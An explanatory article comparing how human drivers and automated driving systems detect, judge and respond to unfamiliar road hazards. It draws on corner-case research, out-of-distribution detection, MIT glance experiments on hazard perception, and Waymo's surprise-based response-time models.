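# How people and automated cars judge unfamiliar road hazards

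## What makes a road hazard unfamiliar, and where a response can come from

An unfamiliar road hazard is a danger whose type or arrangement is new to the driver. Few drivers have seen a mattress slide off a lorry, for example, but most would expect to know immediately that it matters. An automated driving system, meaning the sensors and software that drive a car without a human in control, must get its response from the data its models learned from, rules that engineers wrote, measurements of shape and distance, or staff outside the car.

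Suppose the mattress lands on a motorway seventy metres ahead. To respond well, the driver, human or automated, has to detect that something is there and judge what it may do, such as slide, fold, catch under the next car, or make the driver in the adjoining lane swerve. The driver then has to choose a response, such as braking, changing lane or, if a lorry is close behind, slowing gently and driving over it. A driver can succeed at one step and fail at another. A person can spot the mattress but take it for flattened cardboard, and a car can track it perfectly but brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Evidence that people or machines are good at one step therefore doesn't show how well they do the other two.

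### Four ways to be unfamiliar

Engineers call rare and difficult driving situations "corner cases". In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) described examples in enough detail to be staged and filmed, and ranked them by how hard they expected them to be to detect, from broken camera pixels (easiest) to whole traffic scenarios (hardest). Sorting the examples by what is new in each one is more useful for understanding where a response comes from.

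Sometimes a hazard is unfamiliar because the object itself is new. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a bear standing in a residential street. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, use a kangaroo, which a model will not recognize if its training data come from city streets. They also include ordinary vehicles with a large bullbar or an unusual trailer, so the category has no clear boundary.

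A hazard can also be a known object in an unusual place, such as a tree that a storm has brought down across the road. Any model trained on street scenes has had many examples of trees. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) points out that whether this one causes trouble depends on the model. If the model's recognition of trees depends on where they stand, the fallen tree is effectively an unknown object. Otherwise, it is simply a tree. The road is blocked either way, so the steps after recognition are still needed. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists a reverse case, people on a billboard, where the familiar shape is present but there are no pedestrians.

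A known object can also behave oddly. For example, a car slightly ahead in the next lane might cut in without indicating, or a driver on a side street might ignore the stop sign. Each image on its own may look normal, because the oddness is in the movement. Breitenstein and colleagues put such cases at the top of their ranking because a system can only detect them across a sequence of images.

Finally, a familiar road may have temporarily different rules. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a crossroads where a construction site has added many signs to the usual ones, and a street where cones still direct traffic around an oil spill that is no longer visible. They classify the construction site as a case of known objects in unusual quantity. This seems to understate the problem, because a system could recognise every sign and cone correctly and still fail to work out which sign overrides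 which, or which lane is open.

The category a hazard falls into depends on who is driving. The mattress is a known object in an odd place for a person, but an unknown object for a model whose list of objects contains cars, pedestrians and bicycles but no bedding. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar complaint about fixed catalogues of corner cases, some of which include traffic jams even though BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive the car only in traffic jams.

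### From sensors to steering

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, the sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving software as a pipeline of separate modules. Perception finds and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates where everything is and how fast it is moving. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking.

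Perception, prediction and planning correspond roughly to the three steps above. This arrangement is weak on unfamiliar hazards because later modules depend on what perception detects. If perception misses the mattress, prediction has nothing to forecast and the planner treats the lane as empty. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers may tune the perception module to score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning. A detector with excellent average results on cars and pedestrians can miss every mattress with almost no effect on its score.

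End-to-end systems are one answer to this. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines them as a single neural network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned paths. Many learn by imitation, where training adjusts the network until its output matches what expert drivers did in the recorded situations. Some of these networks have no intermediate list of objects, so an engineer cannot look up whether the system detected the mattress. Others, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), keep object detection or depth estimation as side tasks during training, partly so that people can inspect what the network has detected.

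Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar, though this claim deserves some caution because it concerns rivals' methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's own design, which has two parts. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A slower vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it, handles situations whose meaning is complex. This model builds on Google's Gemini,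 so some of its knowledge comes from outside driving. Such a system might have no driving data with mattresses in it but still have plenty of text and pictures about them.

### What the training data cover

A model's training distribution is the range of situations in the data it learned from, together with how often each one appears. Frequency matters because a model may learn almost nothing about mattresses from three examples among ten million images.

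Schmidt and colleagues define this formally. Let x be a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. A corner case is a new pair for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. This can happen because an otherwise ordinary scene contains an object unlike any in the training data, or because the labels are all familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. On this view, engineers can eliminate any particular corner case by adding enough examples of it to the training data, but it is harder to see how they could do this for every object that might fall off a lorry.

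Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because no two camera images match pixel for pixel and every new one would have probability zero. In practice, whether an image counts as unfamiliar depends largely on how a method measures its closeness to the training images. It also matters whether the difference makes the model's output worse. A car in a shade of green that no training image contained is new, but a decent model will still label it a car. Inputs that differ from the training distribution in a way that makes the model's output unreliable are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD).

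### A fixed list of answers

Much of perception relies on closed-set classifiers, models that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. Such a model cannot answer "I do not know", and the reason is arithmetic. For each class the network computes a raw score z. The standard final step raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes.

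The results always add up to one. Suppose the list is car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the mattress gets raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The output is 73% car, 16% pedestrian and 11% cyclist. Now suppose the image matches nothing on the list well, and the scores are −5.0, −6.5 and −6.9. The output is the same, because the division keeps only the differences between scores. A figure of 73% therefore means only that the image is more like a car than like a pedestrian or cyclist, not that it is probably a car.

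Adding a class such as "background" does not solve this, because the pipeline may assign the mattress to that class and treat that patch of road as empty. Li and colleagues note that a closed-set model may either misclassify an object absent from its training or ignore it. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, contrast such models with open-set detectors, which can explicitly label an object as unknown. Engineers can also add OOD detection, which usually produces an anomaly score that rises as an input looks less like the training data.

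A system without relevant examples still produces an output. The closed-set classifier assigns a label, and an end-to-end network turns any image into a steering command. The question is therefore whether the output has any connection with the hazard.

### Grounds for acting without examples

A car can base its response on an object's geometry. Lidar returns a cloud of points with measured positions, and software can group neighbouring points into an object without first deciding what it is. Bogdoll and colleagues describe an open-set network that assigns points to known classes where it can and clusters the rest without classifying them. The car then detects the mattress as a low, solid object about two metres long, seventy metres ahead. Rain makes the point cloud sparser and noisier, and geometry doesn't show whether the object is soft.

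A hand-written rule can take over from there. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 km/h, with half a second of delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is about 69 metres. A rule that brakes whenever a solid object in the lane is nearly that close would stop the car just short of the mattress, without needing any earlier example of one. The same rule would brake just as hard for a large empty box. Rules can also apply before there is anything to detect. Schmidt and colleagues mention a rule to drive slowly past parked cars because children may appear. Learned systems may have rules around them too. In *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of Waymo's description of its design, Gravell notes a separate safety validator on board and presumes it is not learned.

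Another way to cope is to restrict where the car goes. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to drive. It differs from the training distribution, and Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may still fail to recognise it. There can also be signs that the data cover but the model failed to learn. The mattress is like the rare European sign. It can fall on an approved motorway in fine weather, so restricting where the car drives will not prevent the car from encountering it.

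When a system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the word more narrowly, for the response to a relevant system failure or to leaving the design domain. An automated system's fallback should end in a "minimal risk condition", which the rules define as stable and stopped. On a plain reading, a mattress on an approved road is neither a system failure nor an exit from the design domain. The system's designers therefore have to make sure that such an object can trigger a fallback, and consider whether stopping there is a good idea.

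The car can also request remote assistance, in which staff outside the car answer its questions or suggest a path without driving it directly. California's rules use the term "remote driver" only for a person who steers or brakes from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its staff respond to requests from the car but do not watch it continuously, and that the system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. At motorway speed, a car covers seventy metres in about two and a half seconds, so advice about the falling mattress would almost certainly come too late. It could help at a confusing construction site where the car can stop and wait.

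Remote assistance and fallbacks also need a trigger. If the classifier labels the mattress as background and no other part of the system identifies it as a hazard, nothing prompts the car to request help or slow down.

### The common claim, in two halves

People often contrast human and machine drivers by making two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a person judges a new hazard instantly. The second is that a machine without examples has no basis for a response.

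The claim about people would gain support if drivers who had never met a certain hazard could pick it out from a very brief view, which laboratories can time, and then respond sensibly. It would lose support if they were slow whenever the hazard was unexpected, or quick but wrong, like a driver who swerves into an occupied lane to avoid a carrier bag. It is also hard to define "new". Someone who has never seen a mattress fall off a lorry has still handled mattresses, seen badly tied loads and watched many things fall. If that is why the judgement is so fast, then people too are drawing on examples, but from a far wider range of experience than driving.

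The strongest support for the half of the claim about machines would be a car that mishandled a hazard absent from its data, which no onboard rule or measurement could have caught, and then coped once engineers added examples. A car that braked properly for an object it could not identify would count against the claim. A failure with a thoroughly familiar object would not refute it, but would make missing examples a poor explanation of that crash. The outcome alone will often not show which of these happened. For example, if a car stops short of the mattress only because the lorry in front braked, the stop is no evidence either way.

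## The MIT experiments on recognising a hazard in one glance

Much of the laboratory evidence that people judge road hazards quickly comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020) measured how long drivers need to watch a video of a road to detect a hazard, and how long they need to watch it to choose a way round the hazard. The researchers had in mind cars that drive themselves part of the time, which may hand control back to someone who has been looking at a phone and must make sense of the road from a single glance.

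### Two tests with very short clips

The group collected about 500 eight-second dashcam videos. About half show a hazard that leads to a collision or a near miss, such as an object falling off a truck bed, a moose running into the road, or a sheet of ice flying off a car's roof. The other half show similar roads and conditions without a hazard. The researchers marked the frame in which each hazard became apparent and the first frame in which the driver responded.

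MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes how 49 people sat in front of a large screen with a toy steering wheel and pedals and watched 200 videos for each of two tests. In the detection test, participants saw a burst of visual noise, a snippet of video, and then more noise, before pressing the brake to report a hazard or the accelerator to report none. The visual system keeps processing an image for a moment after it disappears, and the noise, which researchers call a mask, cuts this short.

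The first snippet lasted 750 milliseconds. The next one was shorter after a correct answer and longer after a wrong one, within limits of one frame (33 milliseconds) and one second. Over many trials, the length settles near the shortest view that lets a participant do the task fairly reliably.

The second test used only videos in which the right response was to steer left or right. Each clip stopped at the frame where the original driver began to react, and the participant then turned the wheel. This is harder because the participant has to know what surrounds the hazard, such as a free shoulder on one side and a car in the lane on the other. However, participants only had to choose between left and right, without deciding whether they should steer at all. People can get that decision wrong even with plenty of time, as when a driver sees floodwater and drives into it.

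| Age of drivers | Video needed to detect a hazard | Distance at 65 mph | Video needed to choose left or right | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 6.4 m | 388 ms | 11.3 m |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 11.7 m | 605 ms | 17.6 m |

Older drivers needed 217 milliseconds more than younger ones to choose a direction. A car at 65 mph travels about 6.3 metres in that time, more than its own length.

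### Viewing time and braking time

All these figures are viewing times, meaning how long the video was on the screen. They exclude any thinking after the mask appeared and the time taken to move a foot or hand. MIT News obscures this by writing that people need 390 to 600 milliseconds to "detect and react". Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026) also treat the results as reaction times in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*.

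A driver who has to brake or swerve needs much longer. MIT News reports that people who already have their eyes on the road take about 1.5 seconds from first detecting a hazard to physically avoiding it. In a later paper, *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021) attribute only about 200 milliseconds of such a response to taking in enough visual information. In real traffic, response times depend heavily on how the conflict develops.

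*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) reports an online repeat of the detection test with drivers of similar age. The viewing time they "needed" averaged 228 milliseconds, which was the time at which they answered correctly on 80% of trials. Guessing would give 50%. If a driver either knows the answer or guesses on each trial, 80% correct means knowing it on 60% of trials and guessing right on half of the rest. A driver who sees a fifth of a second of video therefore does far better than chance but is still unsure quite often.

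The difference between age groups has held up in later work. Guidi, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, tested two online samples of 80 drivers with the same kind of video, some of it blurred. Younger drivers needed 265 milliseconds on average in the first sample and 324 in the second, while older drivers needed 409 and 512. Individuals varied a lot. The standard deviation among older drivers in the first sample was 212 milliseconds, so many were as quick as a typical younger driver.

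Changes in vision may partly explain why people respond to hazards more slowly as they age. In *What factors account for age-related decline in hazard perception ability*, Horswill, Marrington and colleagues (2009) gave a video test of hazards to 118 Australian drivers aged 65 and over. Responses slowed with age, but sensitivity to contrast and the area from which a person can take in information at a glance could account for much of the slowing.

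### Why so little video is enough

The eyes usually rest on one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds before moving. A 220-millisecond view therefore allows about one look, with no time to inspect the cars, pedestrians and roadside in turn. Wolfe and colleagues concluded from this that drivers perceive the scene "holistically", without searching it item by item.

Earlier research on still pictures found that people can tell what kind of scene a photograph shows, and whether they could move through it, after less than 100 milliseconds. Psychologists call this first impression the gist of a scene. In *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues tested whether people can also get the gist of a moving road scene. They showed 27 online participants clips filmed around Boston, lasting from 100 milliseconds to four seconds. Participants then saw two later still frames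 and picked the one that would come first. Even the shortest clips helped somewhat, and longer clips helped more. The researchers stress that a tenth of a second is not enough for safe driving. Their task also involved predicting ordinary traffic rather than spotting danger.

Peripheral vision is part of the explanation. Zivli, Wee and colleagues (2025), in *How much visual field loss can you tolerate on the road?*, tracked the gaze of eight drivers and hid part of the video according to where they looked. The drivers had to report whether a hazard was on the left, on the right or absent. They got 80% right with a blank disc 6.8 degrees across at the centre of their gaze. In another block, they could see only through a window around the point of gaze, and they reached the same accuracy with a window 8.3 degrees across in a video 39 degrees wide. Drivers can apparently do much of this task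 with either central or peripheral vision. However, these clips lasted two seconds, so the drivers had time to move their eyes.

Movement also helps drivers judge a hazard. When an object and a driver approach each other, the object's image grows in the driver's eye, an effect researchers call looming. An object of width s at distance d fills an angle of roughly s/d. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time left before contact, so in principle an observer can estimate this time without knowing the object's size or distance.

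Looming is much more useful close up. Suppose a mattress two metres wide lies still in the lane and a car approaches at 100 km/h. From seventy metres, the mattress's image grows by about a sixth of a degree in 220 milliseconds. From twenty metres, it grows by about two and a half degrees in the same time, but by then the car is less than a second away. A driver who recognises the danger at seventy metres is probably relying on other cues, such as the mattress's position in the lane or having seen it tumble there.

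The same object can be harmless or dangerous, so recognising objects is not enough either. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a moose is a hazard only when it is too close to the road. They recorded the brain activity of 16 people watching dashcam videos and tested how early they could use the recordings to predict whether a hazard was present. They could do so from 142 milliseconds after the hazard began, even after accounting for the fact that hazard videos contained more movement. That is about as fast as people categorise ordinary objects and scenes. The sample is small, and a difference in brain activity that a statistical model can detect is not yet a judgement a person could act on. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that recognising hazards must be slow because it depends on context.

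### New on the road, familiar elsewhere

Drivers also use knowledge from outside driving. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argue that such general knowledge explains how people learn from very few examples. They review evidence that infants only a few months old already expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. People also understand from early on that other people are agents with goals. They can fit new things into this existing understanding, and often need only one example of a new handwritten character to recognise it again, draw it and invent similar ones.

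Researchers use the term "intuitive physics" for people's everyday expectations about how things move and fall. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) asked people to judge whether towers of blocks would fall, and in which direction. They compared the answers with the predictions of a program that ran rough physical simulations of each tower, with some uncertainty about where the blocks were. The predictions matched people's judgements well. If drivers do something similar, they can expect a falling mattress to slide, bounce or fold without having seen one fall before.

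Intuitive physics can also be wrong, for example about objects that fall from moving carriers. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983), in *Intuitive Physics*, found that many people believe an object dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. A driver with this belief might misjudge where a falling load will land. However, none of these three works tested drivers, and people's answers to a question about a falling object may differ from what they do when one is coming at them.

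The MIT results fit this account but do not prove it. The videos contain unusual events, but most of the things in them are easy to recognise, and the reported viewing times pool all kinds of hazard, so they don't show whether drivers would be as quick with an object they could not identify. Guidi and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they separated the hazards by type. Drivers needed 453 milliseconds on average for pedestrians, cyclists and animals, compared with 383 for vehicles. Strong blur added 176 milliseconds for the first group and made little difference for vehicles. But pedestrians are familiar, and the difference may come from their smaller size and finer detail.

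### When nobody expects a hazard

Participants in the MIT detection test knew that a hazard might appear at any moment and saw hazards often, whereas real drivers can go for weeks without seeing one. Kosovicheva and colleagues used an enlarged version of the same video set to test how much this difference matters. Sixteen drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips of 333 milliseconds, about one and a half times the average viewing time in the online repeat, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Half the clips contained a hazard in one session, but only 4% did in the other.

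The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. They also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare, 1.4% instead of 8.6%. Their ability to tell clips with hazards from clips without them did not change significantly, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare.

This caution was reasonable in the laboratory because it reduced the total number of mistakes. The rare-hazard session had 500 clips, 20 of them with hazards, so the drivers' error rates work out to about 8 missed hazards and 7 false alarms, or 15 mistakes. At the error rates from the other session, they would have missed only about 4 hazards but raised about 41 false alarms, or 45 mistakes. On a road, though, one missed hazard can do far more harm than many needless touches of the brake.

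In a further experiment with 32 drivers, Kosovicheva and colleagues made hazards rarer still. Drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when one clip in ten contained one, and 56.9% when one in a hundred did. The second figure is less precise because each driver saw only five hazards in that session. Half the drivers had read a warning that people tend to miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference.

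This effect can occur even for very dangerous hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but in the experiment with full feedback, they missed even the most dangerous quarter at least twice as often when hazards were rare. When drivers could correct their answers, the effect for this quarter was no longer statistically significant, so some of the misses may have been slips of the finger.

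It is uncertain how far this carries over to driving. When participants got no feedback after each clip, Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant difference in misses between common and rare hazards (23.6% against 26.6%), although the later analysis by Song and Wolfe did detect a small effect. Drivers do get some feedback, mostly when they notice that they braked unnecessarily, and this could make them slower to respond the next time. Hazards on real roads are also much rarer than one in a hundred short clips. On the other hand, drivers usually have far longer than a third of a second to look, and fear of a crash may keep them more alert than a message reading "incorrect" would.

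These experiments changed how often hazards of any kind appeared, but the mattress is a rare kind of object as well as a rare event. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite a simulator experiment that is closer to this case (Beanland et al., 2014). Drivers had to report every bus and motorcycle, and they were slower to detect whichever type was uncommon on the route. Song and Wolfe note that a surprising object may capture attention or go unseen, and that nobody knows when each will happen on the road.

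### What drivers see before the hazard begins

The detection clips in these later studies end just before the driver in the video responds, when the hazard is clearest. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, also tested earlier moments. They showed 24 young drivers excerpts of 360 milliseconds from 174 videos that each contained a collision or near-collision. The excerpts came from two seconds before the hazard began, half a second before, the moment it began, and just before the driver in the video responded. After each excerpt, the participants clicked where they thought a hazard was most likely.

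Accuracy rose from each point to the next, with the largest gain between two seconds and half a second before the hazard began, meaning the first visible sign of an impending collision. This suggests that drivers use cues in the scene, perhaps a gap between parked cars or a vehicle waiting at a junction, before anything has gone wrong. Participants' clicks also moved closer together over the same interval, so they increasingly agreed about where the danger was.

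The larger gain over that interval may partly reflect its length, since it lasts a second and a half, three times as long as the step that follows it. Participants also saw the four sets of excerpts in successive blocks, so if the same videos appeared in each block, repetition could explain some of the improvement. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the simple idea that drivers judge hazards instantly. A driver who seems to react at once may already have been watching the right place, and a driver who looks up from a phone lacks that preparation.

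Knowing when a hazard will begin, but not where, also helps drivers respond faster. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), Song and Wolfe asked 46 drivers to report as fast as possible whether a hazard was on the left or the right. When a warning sound came half a second before the hazard began, correct responses came an average of 77 milliseconds after it began. The average was 289 milliseconds when the sound and hazard began together, and longer still without any sound. The 77-millisecond average partly reflects anticipation, since the researchers allowed responses before the hazard began and some drivers made them. Accuracy stayed above 90% but was about three percentage points lower with the earliest warning than in a block without sounds.

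### How experience changes the judgement

Hazard perception tests suggest that people recognise danger partly through years of driving, not just through general knowledge. These tests measure how well drivers notice and anticipate situations that may lead to a collision, usually by having them respond quickly while watching a filmed drive.

*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) compared 40 novices, who had held a licence for nine months on average, with 35 drivers who had nearly 13 years of experience. Participants watched 24 clips filmed around the Chinese city of Dalian and clicked a mouse when they detected a potential hazard. In half the clips, the hazard stayed visible as it developed. In the other half, it was hidden for a while, for example when a stopped bus blocked the view of a pedestrian in front of it. Experienced drivers responded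 to more hazards, responded faster to both types and rated the risks higher. Driving experience accounted for about 20% of the variation in response times for visible hazards and about 18% for hidden ones.

The experienced group was also about 16 years older, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of age. In several of the earlier studies that Sun and Hua review, by contrast, novices saw hazards about as soon as experienced drivers did but then took longer to respond. That would mean experience mainly helps drivers judge what the object or road user may do.

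One explanation is that experienced drivers recognise cues from similar situations they remember. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2023) takes this explanation from earlier work. If it is right, human skill is more like learning from examples than the common claim suggests. The Dalian clips mostly showed everyday hazards, such as merging cars, crossing pedestrians and roadworks. Experienced drivers' advantage with these may not extend to a mattress, which they and novices may both judge by what they know from outside driving.

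### Looking without noticing

People concentrating on one task can miss something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in Our Midst*, asked 192 people to watch films of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. During the film, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players. Across all versions of the experiment, 46% of viewers did not notice the woman or the gorilla.

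Drivers who are looking for hazards seem to miss them mostly because they look too late or not at all. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Did you look at the moose?*, recorded the eye movements of eight drivers who watched 262 videos of near-collisions and reported which side the hazard was on. When the drivers got it wrong, their gaze was significantly further from the hazard for the first 185 milliseconds after it began. Relatively few errors came from looking straight at a hazard without seeing it. All the videos contained a hazard and the drivers were not steering, so the study may understate how often people look without seeing on a real road.

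Crowded scenes make misses more likely even when the object is ordinary. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people glancing quickly at traffic scenes sometimes missed pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, even though they expected to see them. Something else in the scene had apparently drawn their attention. Wolfe and colleagues deliberately drew the attention of 100 drivers by flashing an expanding red ring on the video as a hazard began. Drivers responded faster when the ring surrounded the hazard, but missed more hazards when it surrounded a harmless car, sign or pedestrian on the other side.

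## Surprise and response time in Waymo's model of a competent driver

Road designers and crash investigators need to know a driver's whole response time, not just the viewing time that the glance experiments measured. In an influential 2000 paper, Green proposed standard values that depend on how much the driver expects the event. He gave 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, when something suddenly enters the driver's path. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a mattress travels about 42 metres before starting to brake.

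Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that no standard response time can be right, because response time depends on the situation as well as the driver. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which a car ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across experiments, and the time gap between the two cars when the lead car began to brake explained 88% of the variance in these averages. Drivers who followed more closely responded sooner. The 88% doesn't cover differences between drivers in the same experiment, which may still have been wide.

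It is also often unclear when to start measuring response time. Suppose a car on a side road approaches a junction where it should give way, but drives straight out. A driver on the main road could see the car long before it pulled out. This driver's response would look extremely slow if measured from the moment the car came into view, even though there was nothing to respond to for most of that time. Similarly, a driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake and may not react to its brake lights at all.

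### Response as a change of belief

Engström and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, measure response time from the first surprising observation. In their framework, a driver begins with a prior belief, meaning a set of probabilities for what other road users will do next. On an open motorway, the driver may be almost certain that the car ahead will keep going, and therefore expects its image to stay about the same size. If the image starts to grow instead, the driver's belief shifts towards "the car ahead is braking", and further surprising observations shift it more. When the new belief passes a threshold, the driver brakes or swerves. This whole process can happen without conscious thought. Drivers with a low threshold respond quickly but sometimes make an emergency stop for nothing, while those with a high threshold may respond too late.

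There are two common measures of surprise. The first, surprisal, depends only on how improbable an observation o was under the driver's prediction:

surprisal = −log P(o).

The second, Bayesian surprise, measures how much the observation changes the driver's beliefs about the possible states s of the world, such as "braking" and "not braking":

Bayesian surprise = sum over s of P(s | o) × log [P(s | o) / P(s)].

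Here P(s) is the probability of a state before the observation and P(s | o) the probability after it.

To see how a prior belief affects timing, suppose that each observation multiplies the odds that the car ahead is braking by ten, and that the driver acts once the probability passes 90%. For a driver who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the probability rises to 9% after one observation, 50% after two and 91% after three. A driver who has noticed a queue forming and starts at 50% reaches 91% after one observation. If each observation takes a fifth of a second, the first driver responds 0.4 seconds later and travels an extra 11 metres at 100 km/h.

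One measure of surprise can rise while the other falls. Suppose the first observation had a probability of 50% if the car ahead was braking and 5% if it was not. Its surprisal is 4.2 bits for the driver who started at 1% and 1.9 bits for the one who started at 50%. Its Bayesian surprise is 0.18 bits for the first driver and 0.56 bits for the second, whose belief changed much more. The difference matters for unfamiliar hazards because something can be very improbable without being dangerous. A number plate the driver has never seen has a high surprisal, but it does not change the driver's belief about whether the car will brake.

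The arithmetic also suggests why drivers in the glance experiments missed more hazards when hazards were rare. A very short clip may end before someone who initially thinks a hazard is unlikely has seen enough evidence of one.

### Fitting the idea to real near-crashes

Engström and colleagues tested a simple version on videos from SHRP2, a project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people in the United States. For each conflict, annotators marked the first surprising evidence, such as brake lights on a freeway with no traffic ahead. They also marked the moment when the image of the car ahead began to grow faster than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) per second, which the researchers took as the point where the driver could be certain of closing in on it. The interval between these two moments is the ramp-up time. Across 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the best-fitting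 line was

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation between these drivers. The formula predicted the average response times in four earlier simulator experiments better, explaining 62% of the variance. Those averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, so Green's 1.25 seconds would have been far too short for most of them. But the formula's prediction was also 0.8 seconds too short for the slowest experiment. Three of the four experiments had longer ramp-up times than any in the data used to derive the formula.

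Waymo's model represents a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict (NIEON). The researchers therefore left out drivers who had looked away or were drowsy. They also left out one crash and four near-crashes in which the driver did not respond. Because the formula only describes how quickly attentive drivers respond when they do respond, NIEON is a somewhat better driver than a real attentive person, who can still miss things.

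The formula was derived without any cases of falling loads, but applying it to the earlier example of a two-metre mattress lying seventy metres ahead of a car at 100 km/h gives a sense of scale. The mattress's image reaches the threshold rate of growth after 1.3 seconds, when the car is about 33 metres away. The predicted response time is then 1.25 seconds, which happens to match Green's figure for an unexpected event. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 90 metres to stop. An attentive person would have to steer round the mattress or hit it, whereas a car that began braking after half a second would just stop in time.

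Annotating videos by hand is slow and partly subjective. Engström and colleagues also sketched an automatic version, using a simulated car that cuts in from the next lane. A model trained on large amounts of driving data predicts the car's position one second ahead as a set of probabilities. The surprisal s(t) of its actual position then feeds a running total A, which changes at the rate

dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A + noise.

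The constant k sets how much weight surprise gets, and the λ term makes the total, A, decay unless surprising evidence keeps arriving. The simulated driver responds when A passes a threshold. What counts as surprising depends on the training data, just as French and American drivers may expect different things at the same junction.

### A simulated driver that also brakes and steers

NIEON predicts when a driver responds but not what the driver then does. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that also chooses how to brake and steer. The researchers were from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, and *Nature Communications* has since published their work. Waymo calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

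Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. ReD's preferences include keeping its speed, staying in its lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering and, above all, not colliding. It scores each possible plan by its "expected free energy", which is lower, and therefore better, when the plan is likely to lead to preferred observations or would reduce uncertainty. Reducing uncertainty mattered little here because a driver in a sudden conflict has hardly any time to gather information.

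ReD perceives the other vehicle through the size of its image and how fast that image grows, but cannot detect growth below a certain rate. It forecasts many possible paths for the vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. If the current plan seems likely to end badly, surprise accumulates, and ReD searches for a new plan only when surprise reaches a threshold. It compares a limited number of plans because people cannot consider many options under time pressure. It also takes 0.2 seconds to move from the accelerator to the brake.

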